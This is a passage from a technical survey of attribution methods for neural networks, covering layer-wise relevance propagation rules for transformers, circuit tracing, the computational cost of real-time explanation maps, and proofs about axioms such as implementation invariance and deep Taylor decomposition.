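They first proved that the product rule lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. Take y = 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns 12 to the factor 4 and splits the other 12 equally between 2 and 3, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Achtibat and colleagues' rule for multiplying three numbers in one step would give (8, 8, 8). The leave-one-out effects are (24, 24, 24) in every case.

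You et al. then trained two small attention networks without softmax on handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and both networks' maps had at most a negligible correlation with the leave-one-out effects. In a standard transformer, a softmax separates the two products, so the order cannot change in this way. They suggest only that standard attention may have a similar problem.

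They tested the softmax rule on BERT, a language model with 12 layers, using short film reviews from the SST collection and longer ones from IMDB. The removal score in the table is the same kind of area between two curves as in Achtibat and colleagues' tests.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
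| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, constant attention matched the leave-one-out effects much better, while AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal score. On the long reviews, CP-LRP was ahead on both measures, though by only 0.01 in correlation. You et al. suggest that longer reviews contain more related words, which would make the effect of removing any single word less informative.

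Switching from AttnLRP to constant attention one layer at a time helped most around layers 6 and 10 on SST. AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early layers, so using different rules at different depths may work here, as it did for image classifiers.

The two-token head shows why the softmax is hard to handle. You et al. removed a token by masking it, so the remaining tokens' weights again sum to 1. Masking the first token raises the head's output from 1.25 to 2, so that token's leave-one-out effect is −0.75. CP-LRP gives the token a relevance of 0.75, and AttnLRP gives it about 0.32 after assigning half of the score's relevance to the query, so both have the wrong sign. A rule based on the slope at the current input cannot fully capture what happens when a token disappears and the other weights grow.

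Constant attention has the better evidence for predicting the effect of deleting a word, while the Mixtral result favours AttnLRP for mixture-of-experts models. These results do not settle which rule is better in general, because the study by You and colleagues tested one mid-sized language model and masking can create off-distribution inputs.

### Relevance in positional encodings

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a learned vector to each embedding. Many recent models, including LLaMA, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

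Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, pointed out that earlier versions of LRP ignore this information. Suppose one number in an embedding is 3, the positional number added to it is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 4. The basic rule assigns 3 to the embedding and 1 to the position, so a map that shows only the embedding's share loses a quarter of the relevance.

Their method, PA-LRP, uses this rule for learned encodings. For rotary encodings, the position at each layer receives half of the query's relevance and half of the key's. PA-LRP then adds the positive positional relevance from every layer to the positive relevance of the token's embedding.

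On film reviews with LLaMA 2, PA-LRP scored 0.796 on one perturbation measure, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771 on the film reviews, close to the AttnLRP result, so it contains useful information.

The results for image classifiers were mixed. Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. It did better in all six comparisons when they removed the least relevant parts first, but worse in three of six when they removed the most relevant parts first, including both comparisons for the smallest model.

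Part of the improvement comes from how PA-LRP adds up the scores. Without the separate positive totals for each layer, its result on the film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Keeping only positive relevance also means the final map cannot show evidence against the output, and its scores need not add up to the output, even though Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance.

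### Software for different architectures

Achtibat and colleagues provide AttnLRP in a Python library called LXT. The library's faster version replaces parts of the model's code with modified operations, runs an ordinary backward pass, multiplies each embedding by its gradient and adds up the result. The user has to make the replacement before the forward pass; otherwise the code still runs but returns plain gradient times input.

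The library's documentation, PyPI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental and warns that Qwen 3's maps are skewed toward the first token. A high score for that token is therefore weak evidence that it mattered.

For GPT-2, the documentation recommends contrastive explanations, which explain the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. For example, the user might start the backward pass from the logit for "Arctic" minus the logit for "desert". Because the backward pass is linear in this version of LXT, the result is the map for "Arctic" minus the map for "desert".

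The documentation lists the software versions used for testing, which matters because LXT changes code inside other libraries. It also states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

LXT needs a modified copy of the code for every model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by applying rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Libraries such as PyTorch already record these operations to compute gradients.

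PyTorch's computation graph lacks some values that LRP needs. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not store a and b, but LRP uses them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it can reconstruct the missing values. It then completes the postponed step.

With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which is not a transformer. This coverage does not show that the maps are faithful, which Lee and Millan Arias tested on four models. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while gradient times input scored −0.003. DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test, as CP-LRP does, so its tie with AttnLRP is consistent with the small difference between the attention rules in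 Achtibat and colleagues' image test. On questions about a text, DynamicLRP's top-ranked token was part of the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa and 95.1% for Flan-T5.

The paper's suggested rule for a sum a + b needs care. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of a and b, and Bach and colleagues gave this kind of split as their example of a bad rule. If a = 3, b = −2 and the relevance is 1, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, while the basic rule gives 3 and −2. However, the absolute version prevents very large scores.

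### Dual Path Attribution

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how much relevance goes through the attention weights. The method, presented at ICML under the title *Dual Path Attribution*, separates a content path, which includes the attention values and the ungated sum in each MLP, from a control path, which includes the queries, keys and gates.

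The backward pass starts with the weights the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit. At each layer, the method finds the direction in the activations that would raise that logit, holding the other factors constant. A token's score is the dot product of this direction with the token's embedding. The same calculation gives scores for attention heads and neurons.

By default, the value path has a weight of ½, and the query and key paths have ¼ each. AttnLRP's repeated halving gives the same proportions, and both methods use the same approximation of softmax. Moving all the weight to the values gives CP-LRP's rule for attention. Researchers can therefore vary the weights to test the two rules and the options between them.

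The best setting depended on what the user wanted to explain. On Known 1000, a set of short factual prompts, scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

They ran two tests of token scores on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one keeping only the top-ranked tokens and the other removing them. The combined score was 28.1 on Known 1000, compared with 19.6 for the next best method, and 30.2 on film reviews, compared with 11.9. On questions about a text, the lead was small, at 74.8 to 72.4, and the next best method was simply the average attention weight. The main comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it does not show an improvement over other versions of LRP.

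The scores also do not add up to the logit. Biases, including the hidden one in the softmax, absorb about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. This accumulates across layers, and in 200 examples the total relevance at the input differed from the logit by 73% on average. For gradient times input, the difference was 101%.

### Tracing a model's internal components

Every backward method computes relevance for hidden units before it reaches the input, and researchers have used these scores to find the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads to measure their importance.

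Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 a sentence about where ice bears live, which it completed with "Arctic", and used AttnLRP to find neurons that mattered for this answer. One neuron in layer 17 responded to text about cold places. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, found using a sentence about sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons can influence the output, although strong amplification is weaker evidence of their role in ordinary use.

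Activation patching is a more systematic check. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output. This requires a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradient with the factor from LRP's backward pass in a method they called relevance patching (RelP).

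Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts, gradients and RelP, with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because RelP holds the attention weights constant, and they suggest choosing the attention rules more carefully.

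Dual Path Attribution also agreed with patching where the effects were large. Across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of their top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The top of such a ranking is therefore more reliable than the rest.

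Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the RelP rules in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to search for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. In their main task, the model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 by relevance, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form.

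RelP found smaller or more faithful circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. Circuits were also about 100 times smaller when Arora and colleagues measured neuron activations before the MLP's last weighted sum instead of at the MLP's output.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changing their activations changed the answer. All these final tests used the original model, without the constants used in the backward pass.

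## Working out the cost and whether real-time use is possible

The amount of computation a map needs depends mainly on how many times the method runs the network. A forward pass multiplies the activations by each layer's weights once. The backward pass for a map also multiplies by each layer's weights once, in reverse order, so it takes about as much computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) puts a backward pass at twice the computation of a forward pass, which is the usual figure for training. Training also computes derivatives for the weights, which takes a second multiplication per layer. A map doesn't need those derivatives, so the user can switch them off.

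### Counting passes

The gradient map, guided backpropagation and LRP's basic rule each need one forward and one backward pass. The two passes take about two thirds of the computation of a training step on one example.

Some rules need more computation. For the z-plus rule, the code in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) runs each layer forward a second time with its negative weights set to zero, so each layer needs three multiplications instead of two. The alpha-beta rule with a nonzero β needs separate copies for the positive and negative weights, which raises the number to as many as five.

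DeepLIFT adds a forward pass for the reference input, and each further reference adds a forward and a backward pass. If the reference is always the same, such as a black image, the program can store the reference's activations and skip that forward pass. This doesn't work when the references are shuffled DNA, because every input sequence has its own shuffles.

The main alternative for DNA is to replace each letter in turn with each of the other three and record the output. For a sequence of 200 letters, this takes 600 forward passes plus one for the original. DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled reference sequences takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes.

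For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Alber counts 32 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients, 1,000 evaluations for LIME and 3,136 for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. The occlusion figure assumes patches 4 pixels wide. Alber's printed code uses patches 8 pixels wide, which would need 784 evaluations, because doubling the patch width divides that number by four.

### A budget for live video

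A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms per frame. Suppose that each pass takes 5 ms and that passes run one after another:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation or LRP's basic rule | 1 | 1 | 10 ms |
| LRP's z-plus rule | 2 | 1 | 15 ms |
| DeepLIFT, one new reference | 2 | 1 | 15 ms |
| DeepLIFT, 20 new references | 21 | 20 | 205 ms |
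| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 500 ms |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 196 | 0 | 980 ms |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 0 | 5 s |

Only the first three rows fit. The classifier has to run its own forward pass anyway, so a map from LRP's basic rule adds just 5 ms if the program has kept the activations. (The occlusion row leaves out the pass on the uncovered image for the same reason.)

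Batching can shorten these times. A graphics processor (GPU) can run many inputs through the network together, and a small network often leaves much of the processor idle when it handles one image. The 50 steps of integrated gradients are independent, so they can run as one batch, and so can the 196 covered images. If the batch of 50 takes five times as long as a single input, the map takes 50 ms instead of 500 ms. Batching doesn't speed up LRP for a single frame, because its backward pass can't start before the forward pass ends and each layer must be computed after the one above.

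Batching several frames together raises the number of maps per second, but the first frame has to wait for the others. With eight frames per batch, the first waits 233 ms before any computation starts. This delay is fine for recorded video but bad for a live display.

### How many samples Shapley values need

To estimate Shapley values for a network that plays Connect Four, Wäldchen and colleagues averaged over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. They wanted each estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value with 99% confidence.

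Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of orders. If N independent values all lie in a range of width r, the probability that their average is off by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2Nε²/r²)

Setting this equal to the allowed failure rate δ and solving for N gives

N = r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.298 and N is 26,492, which Wäldchen and colleagues round to 26,500.

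However, r = 1 is too small here. The output they explain is the probability of a move, which lies between 0 and 1, so a new piece can change it by anything from −1 to 1. This makes the range 2, and the formula then requires four times as many orders, about 106,000. With 26,500, it guarantees the desired accuracy with a probability of only 47%. The estimates may still be good, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case and most pieces probably change the output much less. The 99% guarantee applies to each piece separately, so covering all 42 pieces of a full board at once requires about 181,000 orders.

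The number of orders needed for one feature does not depend on how many features there are, but each order gets longer as features are added. Going through an order of 196 image patches takes 197 evaluations and gives one change for every patch. Even 26,500 orders would need 5.2 million evaluations, which take more than seven hours at 5 ms each. Wäldchen and colleagues mention two newer sampling schemes whose accuracy improves much faster with the number of evaluations. They kept simple sampling because their inputs were small and the newer schemes have considerable overhead.

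### Memory

A forward pass can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs them again, so the program has to keep them.

Storing the layer outputs of a small network takes little memory. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) lists the layer sizes of a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images of 640 by 135 pixels. Its layers output about 4.7 million numbers in total, or 19 MB at four bytes each. More than half of them come from the first layer, where the feature maps are largest. A batch of 50 such images, as in integrated gradients, would need about 940 MB.

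Large language models are harder to explain. *AtMan* (2023) compared its own method, which needs only forward passes, with a gradient-based method for transformers. The gradient-based method used more than twice as much memory. Even with memory optimisations, it could not run on a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 GB.

One solution is checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest. In a network of 64 equal layers, for example, the program can store the activations of every eighth layer, then recompute eight layers at a time from the nearest stored ones during the backward pass. It never holds more than about 16 layers' activations instead of 64, but it has to do roughly one more forward pass. The 10 ms map would take 15 ms.

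With the best spacing, the memory for activations grows with the square root of the number of layers. The documentation of LXT, the AttnLRP library, likewise gives memory as O(√N) for N layers. It also gives computation as O(1), or constant, which can only refer to the number of passes, because every pass goes through every layer. A network with twice as many equal layers therefore takes about twice as long.

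Jantsch and colleagues make a similar claim for Dual Path Attribution, but about the number of components it scores, such as attention heads and neurons. Their claim is more useful because one backward pass covers all the components, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. Scoring a component still takes a small calculation, but it is negligible compared with a pass through the model.

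### Measured times

Bojarski and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, wanted a real-time tool for debugging self-driving cars. On a GeForce GTX 970M, a laptop GPU, their VisualBackProp took 2.0 ms per map and LRP took 24.6 ms. So even LRP fitted into a 33 ms frame in 2016, although it left only about 8 ms for everything else.

VisualBackProp is fast because it computes much less. It averages all the feature maps in each layer into one. Starting at the deepest convolutional layer, it enlarges this average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it position by position with that layer's average, and repeats with the product until it reaches the image. The backward pass uses neither the network's weights nor its output, so the result can show where the network was active, but not whether a lane marking pushed the steering left or right. For a classifier, the map would be the same for every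 class. Bojarski and colleagues judged by eye that the maps were very similar to LRP's, but the factor of 12 in speed is between methods that compute different things.

More recent measurements suggest that counting passes makes LRP look too fast. Lee and Millan Arias timed several methods on a vision transformer and on the older network VGG16, using consumer hardware:

| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
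|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Gradient times input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| VGG16 | Gradient | 156.8 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG16 | LRP, Zennit library | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 8.9 | 0.90 GB |

The LRP versions took 5 to 10 times as long as the gradient, although each needs only one backward pass. If an iteration is one image, Zennit took 34 ms per map, slightly longer than one frame, and AttnLRP took 166 ms. Extra multiplications explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the software, since developers have optimised the ordinary gradient computation for years and LRP code has to interrupt it at every layer. DynamicLRP also searches the computation graph for missing values, and Lee and Millan Arias expect saving the search paths to speed up repeated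 runs.

Integrated gradients ran out of memory on the 12 GB card used for the vision transformer, so the test could not measure the method's true speed. Processing the integration steps in batches saves time only if each batch fits in memory.

Other comparisons also show that speed depends heavily on the code. Alber timed two LRP programs, iNNvestigate and the older LRP Toolbox, on 512 images with VGG16. On the same processor, iNNvestigate ran the epsilon rule 27 times as fast. On a P100 GPU, it was 426 times as fast as the Toolbox on the processor. iNNvestigate took up to three times as long to set up, but this mattered only for the first few images. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes a version of the AttnLRP rules, written as a modified gradient, that is simpler and faster than the original LXT code.

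Jantsch and colleagues measured Dual Path Attribution on A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory, using four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are the total times in seconds for two sets of prompts:

| Model | Short facts, Dual Path | Short facts, patching | Questions on a text, Dual Path | Questions on a text, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.0 | 14.9 | 129 | 5,371 |
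| Llama 2, 7B | 5.3 | 17.6 | 142 | 7,229 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 4.0 | 10.3 | 119 | 7,337 |
| Mistral, 7B | 5.6 | 17.3 | 171 | 9,604 |

The advantage is about threefold on the short prompts and 42 to 61 times on the longer ones. Memory use was similar for both methods. Jantsch and colleagues report peaks of 17.5 GB for Dual Path Attribution and 15.6 GB for patching with Llama 3.1 on the longer prompts. The model alone takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the stored activations were a small part of the total. This comparison is with patching, which answers a question that takes more computation, and it gives little indication of how Dual Path Attribution compares with AttnLRP.

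### Live maps for generated text

Live explanation is harder for text than for video because a language model produces a new score for every token. The model reuses stored keys and values from earlier tokens, so generating each new token needs only a small forward computation. But a backward pass for that token must go through all the earlier positions, and ordinary text-generation software does not keep the activations this requires.

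*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) deals with models that reason in text about an image. Its example has 2,000 tokens of reasoning and an image divided into 50 regions. Covering each region in turn takes 50 forward passes. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, but only if the user combines all 2,000 tokens into one score. A separate gradient map for every token would need 2,000 backward passes.

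The paper's own method uses attention weights that the model has already computed. For a model with 28 layers and 28 heads per layer, scoring every region for every token takes about 78 million multiplications. A single token's forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 7 billion, so the scoring adds very little. The number of multiplications for scoring rises with the number of layers and heads, and larger models usually have more of both. The paper describes the amount of computation as independent of the model's size, but this is true only of the parameter count. The method is also fast because, like VisualBackProp, it leaves most of the network out of the calculation.

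A live display doesn't have to explain every frame or word, though. Explaining every fifth video frame leaves 167 ms per map, which is enough for AttnLRP at the speed Lee and Millan Arias measured. For text, a user could request a map for one word after the model has finished the sentence.

### Bulk processing, training and pruning

For a stored collection, the total time matters rather than the delay for each item. At 5 ms per pass without batching, explaining a million images would take 2.8 hours with LRP's basic rule, 11 days with occlusion and 58 days with LIME. All three are possible, and a large cluster would make even LIME practical.

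A method that needs only one backward pass per explanation can still take a lot of compute when there are many explanations to produce. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) used gradient times input to study which words help language models predict people's brain activity. Computing the attribution maps took about 1,890 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 312 hours for training the models that predict brain activity. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, maps for brain activity during a Harry Potter text took almost 40 hours, while maps for next-word prediction on the same text took 35 minutes. This is probably because predicting brain activity involves more outputs, and each score to be explained needs its own backward pass.

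A few images after each round of training are enough if the user only wants to watch how the maps develop, as Bojarski and colleagues did with their steering network. Some researchers instead add the map to the training objective, for example to penalise relevance on the background, which requires differentiating the map itself. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Computing the map takes about two and differentiating it about four, so each step takes roughly twice as much compute as usual. Doing the same with 50 steps of integrated gradients would take about 100 times as much compute as ordinary training.

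Pruning makes a network smaller by removing units that contribute little. The backward methods have a clear advantage here because one pass scores every unit. For a network with 10,000 units, averaging scores over 1,000 examples takes LRP 10 seconds at 10 ms per example. Switching off each unit separately takes 10 million forward passes, or 14 hours. With either method, the user does this scoring only once, so the delay matters less than in a live display.

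### Trained explainers

Another way to get fast maps is to train a second network to produce them. For image classifiers, Dabkowski and Gal's *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) trains a network to draw a mask over the image. Training rewards small masks that keep the classifier's score high when only the marked region is visible and lower the score when that region is removed. After training, mapping a new image takes one forward pass through the masking network.

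FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an explainer network to estimate Shapley values. It does not need the correct values as training examples, which would take a great deal of computation to produce. Training repeatedly hides random sets of features, runs the original model, and adjusts the explainer so that its scores for the visible features add up as closely as possible to the change in the model's output. This moves the many model evaluations that sampling needs for each input into training, which happens once.

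At run time, these explainers can be even faster than LRP, since they need no backward pass and no stored activations from the original model. Whether this makes up for the training time depends on the method they replace. If training takes ten hours and the explainer then needs 5 ms per map, it saves time overall after about 7,200 maps compared with LIME at 5 seconds per map, and after 7.2 million maps compared with LRP at 10 ms.

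The explainer also has to be retrained when the model changes, while LRP works on the new weights immediately. Because the explainer is a separate network, it can make its own mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, even where the original model behaves normally. A user can check some of its maps against Shapley sampling, but that is too slow for live use.

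## Checking what has been proved about an explanation

Suppose a program returns the LRP map (0.33, 0.67) for the example network at (1, 2), and its documentation describes the method as theoretically grounded. "Theoretically grounded" could mean that the program applied its propagation rule correctly, that the scores satisfy an axiom (a property specified in advance, such as conservation), or that the inputs with high scores determine the output. Users mostly want to know which inputs determine the output, and proofs about rules and axioms don't establish this.

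For example, the basic rule's map, (3, −2), and the z-plus map, (0.33, 0.67), both satisfy conservation because each adds up to 1. But they differ on which input mattered more and on whether x₂ raised or lowered the output.

A conserving map can even put nearly all the relevance on an input that does nothing. Add a third input to the network and two identical hidden units with opposite outgoing weights:

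y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ + 97 · ReLU(x₃) − 97 · ReLU(x₃)

The new terms always cancel, so x₃ never affects the output. At (1, 2, 1) the output is still 1. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, so it gives 3% of the relevance to h₁ and 97% to the new unit with the positive weight. The map is (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), which adds up to exactly 1.

### Which axioms hold for which methods

The same example shows that z-plus violates implementation invariance. If x₃ were left unconnected, the network would compute the same function, but z-plus would return a different map, (0.33, 0.67, 0).

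Researchers disagree about whether LRP satisfies this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that both LRP and DeepLIFT break it. The chain rule for derivatives gives the same answer whatever the intermediate steps are, they say, but it generally fails for the finite differences that these methods use. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) repeats their conclusion. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as invariant in one table and only conditionally invariant in another.

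Whether LRP is implementation invariant depends on the rule. In a ReLU network, the basic rule is invariant whenever it equals gradient times input, because the gradient depends only on the function. The gamma rule is not invariant, although Sarpong and Commey count it among the common rules. With γ = 1, for example, it gives x₃ a score of 0.96. The epsilon rule is also not invariant when ε is sizeable. Halving a unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged but makes the unit's sum smaller relative to ε, so the unit loses more relevance.

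*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives a counterexample for z-plus on a full-size image classifier, VGG19. The classifier is connected to only one cell in a grid of images. Inserting a linear layer with two extra neurons doesn't change the function the classifier computes, but z-plus then assigns nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells.

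For DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, two small networks are enough:

- ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, because both give 0 whenever x₁ is below 1. At (3, 1) with a zero reference, both output 1, but the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed another requirement, input invariance. They add a constant to the input data, a common preprocessing step, in a way that doesn't affect the model. A reliable saliency map shouldn't change either, but they found that numerous methods gave misleading results after this shift.

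If we add 1 to both inputs in the example and change h₁ to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), every unit has the same value at (2, 3) as it had before at (1, 2). The other two units don't have to change because the added constants cancel there. The gradient is still (3, −1), but gradient times input changes from (3, −2) to (6, −3). DeepLIFT still gives (3, −2) if the user also moves the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but Rescale gives (5.2, −4.2) if the reference stays at (0, 0).

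This table collects the results for ReLU networks. It assumes that every layer uses the same rule and that the z-plus implementation assigns no relevance to biases.

| Method | Scores add up to the output | Implementation invariance | Unaffected by a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input, LRP's basic rule | Only without biases | Yes | No |
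| LRP, z-plus | Yes | No | No |
| LRP, alpha-beta with β above zero | Only if every neuron has contributions of both signs | No | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | To the change from the reference | No | If the reference shifts too |
| Integrated gradients | To the change from the reference | Yes | If the reference shifts too |

Failing the shift test is less serious than breaking implementation invariance. Multiplying by the input implicitly compares it with zero, and after the shift, zero stands for a different image. A user can deal with this by choosing and stating a reference. In LRP, using the w² rule or the rule for bounded pixels in the first layer also solves the problem, because the w² rule ignores the input values and a pixel's bounds shift along with the pixel. If a method breaks implementation invariance, its map depends partly on arbitrary choices in how the network was built.

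### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP's usual theoretical justification is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017. It starts from a formula that is exact as long as a function is linear between the input x and some other point x̃:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (slope for xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root point, and the terms of the sum divide all of f(x) among the inputs.

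Montavon and colleagues applied the Taylor formula to one neuron at a time, working backward, because applying it to a whole network has several problems. A tiny, meaningless change to an image can alter the output greatly, so comparing the image with the nearest root point may explain nothing. Root points can also be hard to find, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy.

Take h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) in the example, which is 1 at (1, 2). Every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root point. Moving from the input in different directions leads to different ones:

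| Direction of the move | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the input values | (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | Basic |
| Along the weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |
| Along the inputs with positive weights | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | Z-plus |

Choosing a propagation rule amounts to choosing a root point. To extend this to deep networks, Montavon and colleagues assumed that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU unit with rescaled weights, so the same rules apply in every layer.

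Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, after Sixt's earlier work had found that some of its rules produce maps that barely depend on a network's later layers. Their first objection concerns the root points. The formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that no ReLU switches on or off between them. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each may be tiny, and the root point must still lie very close to the input, a restriction the method was supposed to remove.

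They then considered how the root point x̃ changes when the input x changes slightly. If the root point stays fixed within each region, the map equals the gradient times (x − x̃). With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input again.

If the root point moves with the input, the theory puts almost no limits on the explanation. Suppose a neuron with activation a has relevance R(a) = w · (a − x̃(a)), where x̃(a) is its root point. The relevance passed to the layer below depends on the slope of R, which is w · (1 − x̃′(a)), and the theory doesn't restrict x̃′. Two users could therefore pick the same root point for this input, let it move differently for nearby inputs, and pass down different amounts of relevance. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

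The assumption about constants is also a problem, because the output changes from one input to another and no single constant can work for all of them. The assumption can hold locally if the root points stay in the right region, but the rules include no check for this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small network with random weights. Every rule they tried put some root points in a different region. Some root points gave exactly the same output as the input, so they could not account for that output. An untrained network is enough here because the aim was to find a counterexample to a general claim.

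Two possible fixes also fail. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root point. But if each unit has a bias of −1, the gradient at the origin is zero, so the origin lies in a different region from any input with a positive output. Smooth activation functions would remove the regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative.

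This removes a reason for trusting z-plus maps, but it doesn't prove that they are bad. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 paper by Holzinger and colleagues that praises LRP for its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method", but deep Taylor decomposition can't support that claim. It also lacks a uniqueness theorem like the one for Shapley values, so it doesn't determine which rule to use.

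### Relevance as optimal transport

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) gives a newer derivation with a uniqueness theorem. It treats relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow into the chosen output must equal that output's value, and each hidden neuron must pass on as much as it receives. Many flows meet these conditions, as the example's conflicting maps show.

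To pick one flow, the user supplies a reference number for every active connection. At each neuron, these numbers give the proportions in which relevance should split. Gibaru and Nyiri look for the flow whose proportions are closest to these, measured by relative entropy, which is zero only when two sets of proportions are equal. They proved that exactly one flow is closest, provided the reference numbers don't add up to zero at any active neuron.

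The known rules correspond to different references:

- The forward contributions, with their signs, give the basic rule.
- The positive contributions alone give z-plus.
- Positive and negative contributions with separate weights give the alpha-beta rule, if every neuron has both kinds.

The theorem has limited power because the smallest relative entropy is always zero, so the best flow copies the reference's proportions exactly, as LRP's formulas already do. Once the user has fixed the split at every neuron and the total at the top, the flow is fully determined. In the example, (3, −2) and (0.33, 0.67) are each the unique optimal map for a different reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful.

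The framework is still useful for studying the rules. For instance, requiring conservation turns the alpha-beta rule into z-plus at any neuron with only positive contributions, which justifies the repair described earlier.

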